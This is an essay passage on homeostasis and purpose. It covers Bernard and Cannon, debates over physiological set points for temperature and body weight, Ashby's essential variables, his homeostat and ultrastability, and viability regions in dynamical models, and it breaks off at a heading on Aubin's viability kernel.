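# Homeostasis, viability limits and whether a system's goals are its own

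## Homeostasis, set points and two kinds of purpose

Homeostasis is the process by which a system actively keeps internal quantities near a value or within a range despite disturbances. The human body regulates its temperature, blood sugar, blood pressure, blood acidity and many other quantities this way, and a person dies if some of them stray too far. Physiologists treat homeostasis as one of the central ideas of their subject. Philosophers became interested in it because regulation looks purposeful. A person shivers, it seems, to stay warm, and a boiler fires at night to keep the house warm. Explanation by ends and the directedness at ends that it describes are both called teleology. Many scientists have distrusted teleology because an end lies in the future and cannot cause what happens now. Regulation seemed to avoid this difficulty, since every step in it has an ordinary present cause.

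### The loop in a body and in a room

Human core temperature (the temperature of the brain and the organs in the chest and belly) normally varies between 36.3 and 37.3 °C over a day, according to figures the American physiologist Walter Cannon gave in 1929. When someone steps out of a warm house into a freezing street, the skin cools at once and the core begins to lose heat. Temperature-sensitive nerve cells in the skin, the spinal cord and the hypothalamus (a small region at the base of the brain) change their rate of firing. On the usual textbook account, the hypothalamus compares this signal with a reference value of about 37 °C, and the mismatch triggers responses. Blood vessels in the skin narrow, so less warm blood reaches the surface and less heat is lost. If that is not enough, muscles shiver and brown fat burns fuel to produce heat. When the core stops cooling, the same nerve cells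 detect the change and the response eases off. If the person overheats, on a hot train for example, the same circuit widens the blood vessels and causes sweating.

Modell, Cliff and colleagues (2015), in *A physiologist's view of homeostasis*, reduced such circuits to a standard teaching diagram. It has a sensor, a set point (the reference value), an error detector that compares the measured value with the set point, a controller that turns the error into commands, and effectors, such as sweat glands and muscles, that carry them out. The circuit works by negative feedback, in which the difference between the actual and reference states drives a change that reduces it. Modell and colleagues caution that a regulated variable is one the body senses, and that the body doesn't sense many of the quantities that change during regulation. Heart rate, for example, rises and falls to keep blood pressure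 steady, but nothing in the circuit measures heart rate directly. They also caution that negative feedback can occur without homeostasis. The reflex that tightens a stretched muscle uses negative feedback but doesn't keep any part of the internal environment constant.

A room thermostat has the same parts. A thermometer measures the air, somebody has set a dial to 20 °C, and when the room cools to 19 °C a switch closes and the boiler runs until the air is back to 20 °C. The simplest thermostats turn the boiler fully on or fully off, whereas the body's responses mostly grow with the size of the deviation. A bigger difference is that the thermostat's dial is an identifiable part, and a person chose its setting. Modell and colleagues define the set point of an engineered system as the value that "the designer or operator of the system wants", and their example is a driver choosing a speed for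 the cruise control. Physiological systems behave as though they had a set point, but Modell and colleagues concede that in most cases nobody knows which cells or molecules would generate such a signal.

### Bernard's internal environment and Cannon's word

From the 1850s, the French physiologist Claude Bernard taught that the tissues of a higher animal live in the plasma and lymph that bathe them, rather than in the outside air or water. He called this liquid the *milieu intérieur*, or internal environment. In his last book, published in 1878, he wrote that its *fixité* is "the condition of free and independent life". Translators usually render *fixité* as "constancy", and generations of students have taken Bernard to mean that the body holds its chemistry at fixed values.

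Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, explain the context of the sentence. Bernard was distinguishing three forms of life. Seeds have latent life. Plants, invertebrates and cold-blooded vertebrates have oscillating life, because their activity rises and falls with outside conditions; a frog slows down when its pond cools. Only birds and mammals have free life, which continues at much the same pace in any weather. To live this way, they have to maintain a supply of water, heat, oxygen and reserves. Bernard wrote of the "relative constancy" of the water and of oxygen that stays "more or less constant". He cared about conditions in which tissues can do their work, and a range is usually enough for that.

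Cannon coined "homeostasis" in 1926, in a short paper for a volume honouring the physiologist Charles Richet, and gave the full account three years later. He avoided "equilibrium" because chemists used it for closed systems in which known forces balance, and a body is open to its surroundings. He chose the prefix *homeo-*, meaning similar, over *homo-*, meaning the same, because the condition "admits some variation". His account has no set point. In the process he described, some sugar floods into loose connective tissue when blood sugar rises and seeps back out when it falls, and nothing compares a measurement with a standard.

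Ramsay and Woods (2014), in *Clarifying the Roles of Homeostasis and Allostasis in Physiological Regulation*, agree that neither man believed in an invariant set point. They trace the notion to biologists who later borrowed it from control engineering. Bechtel and Bich attribute it to the cyberneticists, who studied control in animals and machines in the mid-twentieth century. Some cyberneticists went on to equate purpose itself with negative feedback. Cannon did believe in purpose, which was part of the concept of homeostasis early on, before the set point was added. In 1945 he wrote that "what happens in our bodies is directed toward a useful end", and he accepted that this made homeostasis a teleological idea.

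### Variable, set point, range and limit

Much confusion about homeostasis comes from treating four different things as one. The regulated variable is the quantity that the loop senses and acts on. The set point, if there is one, is the reference value inside the regulator. The normal range describes the values found in healthy bodies. The lethal limit is the value beyond which the organism dies.

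Cannon at least distinguished the common range of blood glucose from the dangerous levels. The common range was 70 to 130 milligrams per decilitre. Serious symptoms began only when the level fell to about 45, and he called the stretch between 45 and 70 the margin of safety. Above 180, sugar spilled into the kidneys. He also noted that a human body can survive cooling to 24 °C, though it is then incapable of activity, while 42 to 43 °C is dangerous if it lasts, because proteins in nerve cells coagulate. Bechtel and Bich (2024) add in *Situating homeostasis in organisms* that human body fluids freeze at about −1.8 °C and that proteins start to lose their shape around 45 °C, so most animals cannot tolerate a hotter core. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby would use the term "essential variable" for a quantity that must stay within limits like these if the system is to survive.

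Each of the four can vary without the others. A narrow range does not prove that a variable is regulated. The core temperature of an Antarctic icefish varies less than that of a large mammal because the fish lives in sea water that stays at the same temperature. Mitchell, Fuller and colleagues (2025) give that example in *Revisiting concepts of thermal physiology*, along with another in which an insulated flask stands in a water bath with a thermostat. The water in the flask has the steadiest temperature in the apparatus, but the thermostat has no contact with it and regulates only the bath.

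In a heatwave, core temperature can climb towards the lethal limit even when the body's regulator is working as well as it ever did. Marino (2026), in *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, describes a person at rest in still, humid air who sweats profusely but hardly cools, because the sweat cannot evaporate. Modell and colleagues obscure the difference between what the regulator maintains and what the body can survive when they treat "relatively constant" as a stand-in for "within the range compatible with viability". A core temperature of 35 °C is well outside the normal range but far from lethal.

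### Does the body store a set point?

For some decades thermal physiologists looked for a physical set point for body temperature. The hypothalamus was the obvious place to look, since warming or cooling it by about 1 °C can trigger the full set of responses to heat or cold. It also contains nerve cells whose firing does not change with temperature, and these seemed a likely source of a fixed reference signal. In this model, a single controller compared the temperature of the hypothalamus with the reference and triggered every response.

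The evidence reviewed by Mitchell and colleagues tells against it. Some mammals can cool the hypothalamus below the temperature of the blood that supplies it while the rest of the core stays as it was, so the hypothalamus cannot be the only site that counts. In unrestrained pigs its temperature often drifted by a whole degree without any visible response, although experimenters can provoke responses with changes of tenths of a degree. In goats, sensors in the trunk and in the brain contribute about equally to the control of heat production and of cooling by evaporation. The relevant input seems to be a blend of many temperatures, which physiologists approximate as

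T = w·T(core) + (1 − w)·T(skin),

where w is the weight of the core. But w differs from one response to another. Skin temperature counts for more in human behaviour, such as putting on a coat, than it does in sweating. With no common input, it is hard to see what a central comparison would compare.

The physiologist Andrej Romanovsky rejected the single controller in *Thermoregulation* (2007), and in *The thermoregulation system and how it works* (2018) he described a "dynamic federation of independent thermoeffector loops". Each response has its own pathway from sensor to effector and its own threshold. The loops stay coordinated because they all act on the same body, so each responds to the temperature changes the others cause. *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system* (Imeri, 2017) explains that this resembles central command because the thresholds have evolved to start low-energy responses,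 such as narrowing the skin's blood vessels, before high-energy ones, such as shivering. McAllen, Tanaka and colleagues (2010) point out in *Multiple thermoregulatory effectors with independent central controls* that evolution also makes the arrangement likely, because the responses would have appeared one at a time, each on top of those already there.

A little algebra shows how regulation can work without a target. Over the working range, each response roughly follows the rule

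R − R₀ = α(T − T₀),

where R is the strength of the response, R₀ its resting level, T the blended body temperature, T₀ the threshold at which the response begins, and α its gain, or sensitivity. Take sweating, for which R₀ is zero, and let R stand for the heat it removes. A runner's muscles produce surplus heat at a rate L. If sweat alone has to deal with it, her temperature stops rising when R equals L, and therefore at

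T = T₀ + L/α.

Her temperature settles above the threshold, and the harder she runs, the higher it settles. If her temperature returned to T₀ while she was still running, the sweating would stop and she would heat up again. Training in hot weather raises α, so the same run warms her less.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that a mammal's body temperature is never at a set point and that nothing in the animal works to bring it there. Confusingly, they still use "set point" for each response's threshold, T₀. They call the temperature at which heat gains and losses balance, such as the familiar 37 °C, the operating point. They also list some forty definitions of "set-point" from the literature and judge most of them faulty, including the "desired value" definition from Modell's group.

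Their own model is a water tank. A float on a lever opens an outlet valve as the water rises, and another opens an inlet valve as it falls. When water is poured in, the level rises until outflow matches inflow, then stays there. No part of the tank represents a target level. The length of the levers fixes where the water settles, and one could fairly object that this is a set point. But that changes the term's meaning from a standard the system compares its state against to any feature of its build that determines the outcome. A flush toilet uses the same mechanism, and the chapter *The Engineering of Purpose* uses it to introduce feedback. A line inside the cistern often marks the level the householder wants, and the householder can adjust the float to match it, but the valve works the same without the line.

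Non-living systems can also regulate themselves without anyone entering a set point. *Artificial homeostatic temperature regulation via bio-inspired feedback mechanisms* (2023) describes an electronic temperature regulator whose set point follows from the properties of its circuit.

*Fundamental Concepts of Human Thermoregulation and Adaptation to Heat*, a 2020 review, still uses the older picture, in which the hypothalamus contains a thermostat. Others, such as Ramsay and Woods, use "set point" only for something an observer infers when an animal resists change in some quantity. The case against a stored reference seems strong for temperature, but it would be rash to extend it to every regulated quantity without separate evidence. *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points* (2018) does argue, on statistical grounds, that blood calcium and glucose have no set points.

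If the body has no internal setting of 37 °C, something else must explain that temperature, and physiologists know surprisingly little about what it is. Marino's calculation assumes that early primates lived in surroundings of about 25 °C and that the body's heat production rises by 8.6 per cent for each degree of core temperature. It then finds the core temperature at which one extra degree also widens the gap between body and surroundings by 8.6 per cent. That gap is 1/0.086, or 11.6 degrees, which puts the core at 36.6 °C. Marino claims only that this makes the figure plausible, and even that may be too strong, because the result is always the surrounding temperature plus 11.6 degrees. Assuming an ancient climate of 20 °C would have given 31.6 °C.

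### Body weight, where the dispute is still open

The set-point theory of body weight goes back to the early 1950s, when Kennedy proposed that a signal from body fat reaches the brain, which compares it with a target level and adjusts appetite and energy use. The discovery of leptin, a hormone that fat tissue releases, fitted this proposal well. Later findings fitted it less well, according to *Physiological and Epigenetic Features of Yoyo Dieting and Weight Control* (2019). For instance, infusions of leptin in mice gave little support to the idea that a high level of the hormone defines a set point for obesity.

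The rival view is that weight settles at a level without having a target. A lake drained by a stream also keeps a fairly steady level without a target, because more water leaves when the lake is high. Similarly, a heavier body burns more energy, so at a given intake its weight eventually stops rising. In *Nutrigenomics of Body Weight Regulation*, Keijer, Hoevenaars and colleagues (2014) favour this settling-point model, in which weight results from a person's genes and circumstances together. They argue that a biological target is hard to reconcile with the worldwide rise in obesity.

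The best evidence against passive settling comes from forced feeding. *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain* (2020) reports that animals given surplus calories by tube eat less of their own accord, and that after the tube feeding ends they keep undereating until they return to their original weight. Two rhesus monkeys ate nothing for up to 35 days. Passive settling would bring an overfed animal back to its old weight slowly while it ate as usual, and would not explain a fast. Two monkeys are a small sample, but the experiments with rats support the same conclusion. The paper also emphasizes that gaining ten kilograms over midlife amounts to an error of about 0.2 per cent in the energy eaten. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because passive settling would keep the error small too.

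Defenders of the set point can answer the argument from obesity by saying that the set point can move. *Molecular Mechanisms Against Successful Weight Loss and Promising Treatment Options in Obesity* (2025) cites evidence that it shifts upward after prolonged overeating. But a set point that follows weight wherever it goes explains nothing, so the theory needs independent evidence of where the set point is. The dual intervention point model is a compromise that combines the two approaches, and *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans* (2018) found no consensus on which of the three is right.

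### Targets that move

Fever, unlike body weight, provides an independent sign of what the body is regulating towards. A patient whose temperature is rising to 39 °C shivers and asks for another blanket, which makes the body hotter. A marathon runner with the same temperature sweats heavily, which cools the body. The older explanation is that the patient's set point has risen. If temperature is instead controlled by separate loops, as Imeri explains, the illness has raised the thresholds of the various responses, while the runner's thresholds are unchanged and heat production has pushed body temperature past them. On either account, the way a system responds to deviation shows what it regulates towards, which a record of its values alone may not.

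Shifts of this kind are common. Some hibernating mammals, for example, still regulate their temperature, but at a much lower level. In 1990 the physiologist Nicholas Mrosovsky proposed calling such changes rheostasis. Two years earlier, Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer had coined a term that proved more successful, allostasis, or "stability through change". They held that an efficient body anticipates its needs and adjusts the values it maintains to meet them, for example by raising blood pressure in a stressful environment. They wanted allostasis to replace homeostasis, which they took to mean correcting departures from a fixed value after they occur. Critics reply that Cannon never described homeostasis that way and that the new word adds little. The meaning of allostasis has also drifted. Sterling and Eyer used it for efficient regulation, but many authors now use it for the strain that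 prolonged adjustment puts on the body.

The dispute is partly about words, but Ramsay and Woods describe a case where it affects how the data are interpreted. Blood glucose dips shortly before a meal. Some researchers interpret the dip as an error that makes the animal eat, but it can equally be a preparation for the meal that limits the coming rise in blood sugar. Whether the dip is a failure of regulation or an instance of it depends on which target one attributes to the animal, and that can't be determined from the glucose curve alone.

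Bechtel and Bich think one can judge a shift in a set point by whether it helps the organism maintain the conditions in which it can stay alive and active. A fever of one or two degrees, for example, helps against infection, but a rise of four or five does not. This is also Bernard and Cannon's standard, and it is sensible. But the body has sensors for temperature and glucose and, as far as anyone knows, none for staying alive. So if regulation is for survival, the purpose that explains the feedback loops is not a value in any of them.

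### Extrinsic and intrinsic purpose

An extrinsic purpose is one that a maker, user or observer gives to a thing. The thermostat's 20 °C setting is an example. The person who turned the dial wanted a warm room, and if she turns it to 12 °C before a holiday, the thermostat will hold 12 °C just as reliably. Neither setting is better for the thermostat itself.

An intrinsic purpose is an end a thing has because of what it is and does, regardless of who made it or observes it. A typical example is a stray dog panting in the sun. Nobody gave the dog the task of staying below 42 °C, and the dog itself dies if panting fails to keep it cool enough.

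Most people will feel that the thermostat and the dog differ, but it is hard to say how. Both use negative feedback. The thermostat has a dial and the dog does not, but the float tank and the electronic circuit have no dial either. A stable value can also be nobody's purpose. The Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics, mentions the balance of power between two countries, a homeostatic state that presumably neither of them wants. The dog's purpose is open to doubt too. If physiologists only infer its set point from its behaviour, its purpose could be assigned by the observer, much as the thermostat's is assigned by the householder. Does a regulated value count as the system's own goal, and if so, why?

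## Ashby's essential variables and the homeostat

The body's feedback loops seem to serve survival, but nothing in the body measures survival. W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist who directed research at Barnwood House, a mental hospital in Gloucester, defined survival in measurable terms as part of a theory of learning. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) set out to show that a brain can be a machine and still behave purposefully, which some of his contemporaries thought impossible. His standard example was a kitten that meets an open fire for the first time. It may sniff at the flames, paw at them or walk into them. An experienced cat sits where its skin is neither too hot nor too cold, and moves when the fire flares up or dies down.

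The cat behaves better than the kitten, and Ashby needed to define "better". He called behaviour adaptive if it maintains the animal's essential variables within physiological limits. He rejected the suggestion that behaviour is adaptive if the animal responds correctly to a stimulus, because "correctly" could only mean whatever the experimenter thinks the animal ought to do. Under Ashby's definition, whether behaviour is adaptive depends on which variables are essential and where their limits lie.

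### Which variables are essential

No matter or energy disappears when an animal dies. Yet a live horse and a dead one, Ashby remarked, "fetch quite different prices in the market", so he thought there must be an objective way to define the difference. In section 3/14 of the first edition, he proposed that an animal stays alive only while certain variables remain within certain limits, and that both the variables and the limits "are fixed when we have named the species". Later theorists call these limits viability limits, the values of the essential variables beyond which the system no longer exists as that system.

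An animal's variables differ greatly in how much they matter to its survival. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one is trivial, but if his systolic blood pressure (the peak pressure at each heartbeat) drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, he will soon die. Essential variables are also closely linked, and Ashby made this part of their definition. When a rat's pulse falls to zero, for example, its breathing soon stops, its body cools to room temperature and bacteria multiply in its tissues. This linkage lets an observer predict the other variables from any one of them, but it mixes causes of death, such as the stopped heart, with signs of it, such as the bacteria that multiply after death.

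The limits are less clear than the definition suggests. Ashby put those for blood glucose at about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent (60 and 180 milligrams per decilitre), neither of which is lethal. The lower limit falls within Cannon's margin of safety, and above the upper one the body begins to lose glucose in the urine. Ashby sometimes wrote of "physiological" limits, sometimes of "normal" ones and sometimes of the extreme limits compatible with life, and these can be far apart.

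Ashby also applied the idea widely. A house roof keeps the skin's dryness more constant, and a car's brakes keep the stress on its passengers' bones within narrower limits. But he left out behaviour that serves reproduction, so his account does not cover a bird that risks its life to feed its chicks. He asked whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was, by this standard, better adapted than Archimedes, but answered only that he was dealing mainly with simpler creatures.

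### The displacement test

Ashby thought an experimenter could find the essential variables without knowing any physiology. She would start members of a species from many different states, each with some variable far from its usual value, and watch what happened. Some deviations die away, as when cut hair grows back. Others grow until "the 'machine' changes to something very different from what it was originally". Ashby claimed that this separates the essential variables from the rest "quite objectively". He conceded that the line isn't sharp, but said he needed only a rough order of importance.

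A dog that loses a leg fits neither outcome, because it stays three-legged and the deviation neither dies away nor grows. A rough ranking can accommodate such cases, but the phrase "something very different" is a bigger problem. When a tadpole's thyroid hormone rises, changes spread through its whole body until the gills and tail are gone. Judged only by how the variables behave, this is a deviation that grows until the machine has become something else. Biologists say the tadpole has turned into a frog, not that it has died, because they already count tadpole and frog as one animal.

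The test therefore requires someone to have said what counts as the same machine, as Ashby did when he named the species. Once people agree on what a live rat is, they can find out by experiment which variables it depends on and how far each can move. These are facts about rats that nobody chooses, but the experiments don't establish what counts as a live rat. Di Paolo (2006), in lecture slides on Ashby's ideas, writes that an organism outside its limits faces "disintegration and/or loss of identity". An observer may be able to see disintegration without much theory, but needs an account of what the organism's identity was to recognise its loss.

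The boundary of the system raises a similar difficulty. Ashby wrote that the line between an organism and its environment is obvious anatomically but partly arbitrary functionally. When a mechanic with an artificial arm repairs an engine, one can count the arm as part of the man or as part of the machinery he is struggling with. Ashby drew the line wherever it suited the problem, since he treated organism and environment as one system. That is harmless in a theory of learning, but it matters more if one wants to know whose variables the essential variables are.

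### Survival as a kind of stability

Ashby defined stability relative to a region of possible states that somebody has marked out. A system is stable in that region if it never leaves after starting inside it. Suppose a thermostat lets the temperature of a bath swing between 36 and 38 °C. With this same behaviour, the bath is stable in the region from 35 to 39 °C and unstable in the region from 36.5 to 37.5 °C. A system's behaviour is then adaptive if the system is stable in the region where all the essential variables lie within their limits.

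Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) puts the point more formally. Let M₁, M₂, …, Mₖ be all the states in which a certain mouse is alive, and let C be an event that changes the mouse's state. If the mouse always survives C, then each of the resulting states C(M₁), C(M₂), …, C(Mₖ) is also one of M₁ to Mₖ. This is what it means for the set of living states to be stable under C. Ashby concluded that survival and stability correspond exactly, so any theorem about one carries over to the other.

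The correspondence is sound, but it holds for any set of states. The states in which the mouse is dead also form a stable set, and a more secure one, since nothing can bring the mouse back to life. There is no reason in the formalism to prefer one set to the other. The preference comes from the choice of M₁ to Mₖ, which Ashby described as the states that keep the essential variables within "assigned" limits, without saying who assigns them.

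Ashby seems to have been comfortable with this. In *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), he argued that no organisation is good in an absolute sense, because how well it serves depends on the setting and the standard used to judge it. Conant and Ashby (1970) later treated that standard as an input to their theory of regulation. They said that the set of outcomes that count as good is one of the things people have to identify before they can analyse regulation.

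### How the homeostat worked

Ashby built a machine to test his reasoning and called it the homeostat, after Cannon's word "homeostasis". But the philosopher Stefano Franchi (2016) notes in *General Homeostasis, Passive Life, and the Challenge to Autonomy* that Ashby had worked out his theory well before he knew Cannon's work. The machine suited the ambitions of cybernetics, which Bich and Menatti (2025), in *Homeostasis and Health*, describe as a search for a minimal abstract mechanism that controls variables in both organisms and machines.

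The homeostat had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top that could swing to either side of centre. Each magnet carried a wire that dipped into a trough of water with an electrode at each end. As the magnet swung, the wire's voltage changed, and a valve circuit turned this voltage into a current roughly proportional to the magnet's distance from the centre. Each unit sent its current to the other three and could also feed it back to itself. The incoming currents ran through coils around the magnet and pushed it one way or the other.

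Before a current reached its coil it passed through two controls. One set its direction, and so whether it pushed the magnet left or right. The other set how much of the current got through. If x₁ to x₄ are the distances of the four magnets from the centre, and the water damps their swing heavily, the first magnet moves at a rate of roughly

dx₁/dt = a₁₁x₁ + a₁₂x₂ + a₁₃x₃ + a₁₄x₄,

and the other three follow equations of the same form. Each coefficient a combines the two controls on one connection, with its sign given by the direction and its size by the strength. There are sixteen connections and so thirty-two controls.

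The simplest case is a single unit connected only to itself, for which dx/dt = ax. If a is negative, the current pushes a displaced magnet back to the centre. If a is positive, the current pushes it further and further to one side. With several units, the outcome depends on all the coefficients together. Ashby emphasised that connecting two stable systems can produce an unstable whole, and that connecting two unstable ones can produce a stable whole.

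So far this is ordinary feedback, and a person would have to find settings that work. Ashby added to each unit a stepping switch with 25 positions that could replace the hand controls on a connection. He took the electrical values for these positions from a published table of random numbers. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and the unit's switch moved to a new position every two or three seconds for as long as the magnet stayed beyond that point. The four switches together had 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations of positions.

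In one recorded run, Ashby used a single unit connected to itself and reversed the connection by hand, which made the unit unstable. The magnet ran past the limit, the switch stepped once, and the new setting happened to be stable. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth brought the magnet back. In another run, with two units, he reversed the effect of the first on the second. The switch stopped at a setting that reversed the effect of the second on the first, so the two reversals cancelled out around the loop.

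Ashby also tried complications he had not thought of when he built the homeostat. He tied two magnets together with a light glass fibre so that they could only move as one. The system became unstable, stepped to a new setting and steadied. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable again, because the new setting worked only with the fibre in place.

### Ultrastability

A system is ultrastable, in Ashby's term, if it changes its own parameters whenever an essential variable leaves its limits, until stability returns. An ordinary thermostat has one feedback loop, while an ultrastable system has a second loop that changes the first only when the first stops working. Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot that keeps an aeroplane level. If a mechanic connects the pilot to the ailerons the wrong way round, it will make a slight roll worse until the plane turns over. A homeostat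 connected the same way would also make the roll worse at first, but once the roll passed its limit, it would start changing its settings and keep the first one that levelled the plane.

The second loop has no information about which setting would be better. Ashby described trial and error in which the organism makes trials only when it is "dissatisfied" or "irritated". Each trial is merely different from the last, and the series ends with the first one that brings relief. He found the same pattern in *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that the zoologist Herbert Jennings had studied. When Jennings sent a cloud of carmine particles at it, the animal at first carried on as usual, then bent to one side, then briefly reversed the beat of its cilia, then contracted into its tube. If the carmine still came, it eventually broke loose and swam away. Jennings saw that aimless changes can produce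 adaptation if something rejects the bad ones and keeps the good, and Ashby supplied a mechanism that could do the rejecting.

The mechanism is slow, as Ashby showed with some discouraging arithmetic. Suppose each new setting has a one in ten chance of being stable in any given environment, and that the system takes one second on average to find a setting for one environment. A single setting that suits N environments then takes on average

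t = (1/10) × 10ᴺ seconds.

Adapting to three environments takes about a minute and a half, but adapting to twenty takes 3.2 billion centuries. The homeostat also lost its old settings when it found new ones, and it could only succeed or fail completely, whereas a puppy gets steadier on its legs day by day. Ashby proposed dividing the system into parts that can adapt more or less independently, so that each can keep the settings it has found while the others continue searching. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Steve Battle reports that a simulated homeostat controlling a simulated robot also took longer to settle as he added units.

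### Where the machine's limits came from

Ashby set the homeostat's limit by building the relay to close at about 45 degrees. If he had built it to close at 30 degrees, the homeostat would have kept its magnets within 30 degrees instead. The machine found a combination of settings that nobody had picked, but Ashby had decided what the settings were for.

In a passage on "the control of aim", Ashby showed that anyone who moves the limits changes the goal the system seeks. He imagined an ultrastable system that keeps its variables between 0 and 10 and senses an outside quantity A through a device that converts a value a into 5a − 20. The system will settle only when 5a − 20 lies between 0 and 10, so a must lie between 4 and 6, and an observer would say that the system seeks the value 5. If someone adjusts the device to transmit 5a + 5, the same system holds a between −1 and 1 and appears to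 seek zero. Ashby also described a mobile machine that seeks bright light. It will head for red places if a red filter is put over its sensor, and for green places if the filter is green.

The angle at which the relay closes triggers a search, but it is not a viability limit in the full sense, which is the point of breakdown. Ashby drew this distinction for animals, whose triggers must lie inside the lethal limits for the search to begin in time. He cited a seven-year-old girl who had never been able to feel pain. When she was one, her parents noticed that her arm was crooked, and an X-ray showed a fracture and dislocation that she had never complained of. Her mother several times smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove. The girl had the same viability limits as any other child, but lacked a trigger that would have kept her away from them. The homeostat had triggers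 but no breakdown for them to prevent, since a magnet at 50 degrees did the machine no harm.

In *Design for a Brain*, genes play the part for an animal that Ashby played for the homeostat. He listed six things that an animal's genes must specify if it is to grow into an ultrastable organism, including the essential variables of the species and triggers placed in the right relation to their limits. He argued that natural selection could have built up such an arrangement by small steps. Elsewhere he denied that any system sets its own standard unaided. According to Jeffrey Goldstein's introduction to a reprint of *Principles of the self-organizing system*, Ashby wanted to refute the idea that a machine or an organism can change its own organisation by itself. In the homeostat, one level of the machine resets another at random, which looks like self-organisation.

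### Are living things passive?

With its magnets centred, the homeostat does nothing until something pushes them. If living things are homeostats on a larger scale, they too would act only when disturbed, and only to get back to rest. Franchi drew this conclusion in *Homeostats for the 21st Century?* (2013), an article on simulating Ashby's machine, published with several replies in *Constructivist Foundations*. On his reading, life for Ashby is passive, because outside disturbances set it going; contingent, because the settings it arrives at are a matter of luck; and heteronomous, because something other than the organism governs it. The philosopher Hans Jonas and the biologist Francisco Varela held instead that living things are autonomous.

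Some of what Ashby wrote supports this reading. His organisms make trials only when irritated. He cared about keeping the essential variables constant, and thought other activity important "only in so far as it contributes to this end". But the preface to the first edition also describes a complex system such as a brain as "self-preserving through active and complex behaviour". *Interpreting Ashby*, one of the replies, traces the disagreement to the two editions of the book. It argues that the passive reading follows directly from the second edition, published in 1960, and that the first allows the opposite reading.

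The 1960 edition had a new subtitle, *The origin of adaptive behaviour*, and 22 chapters in place of the original 24. In its closing summary, Ashby treats adaptation as one case of a far more general rule, that all isolated systems whose present state determines their next one "go towards states of equilibrium" (quoted in Cosma Shalizi, *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*). If so, an animal that settles into adapted behaviour does only what a pendulum does when it comes to rest, and it is easy to see why readers of this edition found the view passive. Shalizi considers the claim an overstatement, because some chaotic systems never settle, though he thinks Ashby "really was on to something".

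Franchi thought that passive life was worth exploring with updated homeostats, and he didn't accuse Ashby of a blunder. In his *Author's Response* to the commentators, he warned against mistaking this exploration for a thesis about what life is. One reply, *Ashby's Passive Contingent Machines Are not Alive*, accepts his reading of Ashby but sees no promise in the theory, since living beings actively pursue goals. Another, *Standing on the Broad Shoulders of Ashby* (2013), rejects the reading, because an organism that keeps a variable steady need not be inactive. By 2016 Franchi was arguing that Ashby's view cuts across the distinction between autonomy and heteronomy.

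Matthew Egbert (2013) made two objections. The first is the title of his reply, *For Biological Systems, Maintaining Essential Variables Within Viability Limits Is Not Passive*. The second is that Ashby built the homeostat to study adaptivity, the ability to adjust when conditions change. Autonomy is a related but separate property, so Egbert thinks Ashby's work neither contradicts modern theories of autonomy nor directly supports them. He recommends studying the intersection of the two properties. By contrast, Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, call Ashby's approach "radically incompatible" with the theory of autopoiesis, which holds that living things continually produce themselves.

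Egbert's second objection seems right as a description of what Ashby was doing, and it means that the homeostat cannot settle whether living things are autonomous. *Design for a Brain* itself supports his first objection. Ashby wrote that the forces of the environment, "and even the drift of time", push the essential variables away from where they should be. An animal asleep in a quiet room is still using up its reserves, and its blood glucose would fall dangerously low if its liver stopped releasing more. Its condition is precarious, meaning that it leads to breakdown unless the animal acts to prevent it. The homeostat's magnets can stay centred for as long as the power lasts. If someone unplugs it, the magnets and switches remain as they were and will work again when the power returns. Ashby's definition of survival applies equally to the animal and the machine, because it requires only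 that the variables stay within given limits, regardless of what keeps them there.

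## Viability regions in mathematics

Ashby defined survival as keeping essential variables within assigned limits. Like him, the mathematicians who took up his idea mostly left others to set the limits, and they studied what follows once the limits are set. One result is that a system can be well within all of its limits and already have no way of staying there.

### Limits as the edge of a region

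A state space has one dimension for each of a system's variables, so each point in it represents one complete state. A crude model of a rat might have two variables, core temperature and blood glucose. Its state space is then a plane, and a rat at 37.5 °C with 110 milligrams of glucose per decilitre corresponds to one point on it. As the rat warms up or uses its glucose, the point moves, and the model's equations give the point's velocity at any position.

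The viability region is the set of all states within the viability limits, and the viability boundary is its edge. If the rat's temperature and glucose each have a highest and a lowest survivable value, the region is a rectangle. A variable without limits, such as the rat's position in its cage, adds a dimension to the space but does not change the limits on temperature and glucose.

Connor McShaffrey and Randall Beer, who work on cognitive science at Indiana University, have given an exact condition for death in such models. In the notation of McShaffrey and Beer (2026), in *Viability Space Decomposition*, x is the state and F(x) its velocity. Let n be an arrow that points straight out of the region at the boundary. The organism dies when x is on the boundary and

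F(x) · n > 0,

which means that the state is moving outwards. An organism whose state touches the boundary and then turns back is still alive. Once the condition holds, the equations no longer apply, and the organism's variables drop out of the model.

Dying is therefore a process that happens inside the region, during life, and ends in the single moment of death. McShaffrey and Beer warn against identifying death with the state in which everything comes to rest. A rat's body takes hours to cool to room temperature, but the rat has stopped existing well before then.

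### Alive but already doomed

Some states in a viability region eventually lead to the condition for death, and others never do. McShaffrey and Beer call the first kind transiently viable and the second asymptotically viable, but we can call them "doomed" and "surviving". A system in a doomed state is still alive by the definition, because every variable is within its limits.

Knowing where a system would settle if nothing stopped it helps show whether it can survive. McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2025), in *Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology*, illustrate the possibilities with real cells. A gut bacterium with enough glucose, at a reasonable temperature, has a steady state well inside its limits and returns to it from any nearby state. A yeast cell that has glucose but none of the other nutrients it needs for growth is heading for a state outside its limits. It produces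 reactive oxygen compounds until they kill it, so all its states are doomed. A cell with damaged DNA can be harder to judge, because it may have a healthy steady state but the path back may cross the boundary. Some cells with intermediate damage recover and others die.

"Never" is an idealisation, since no real organism survives for ever. If a model includes random disturbances of unlimited size, one will eventually push the system out of the viable region, so every state is doomed. One can still ask how long the system is likely to last from each starting point. McShaffrey and Beer report that with moderate noise, the sharp line between surviving and doomed states becomes a band across which the expected lifespan changes steeply.

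### Aubin's viability kernel

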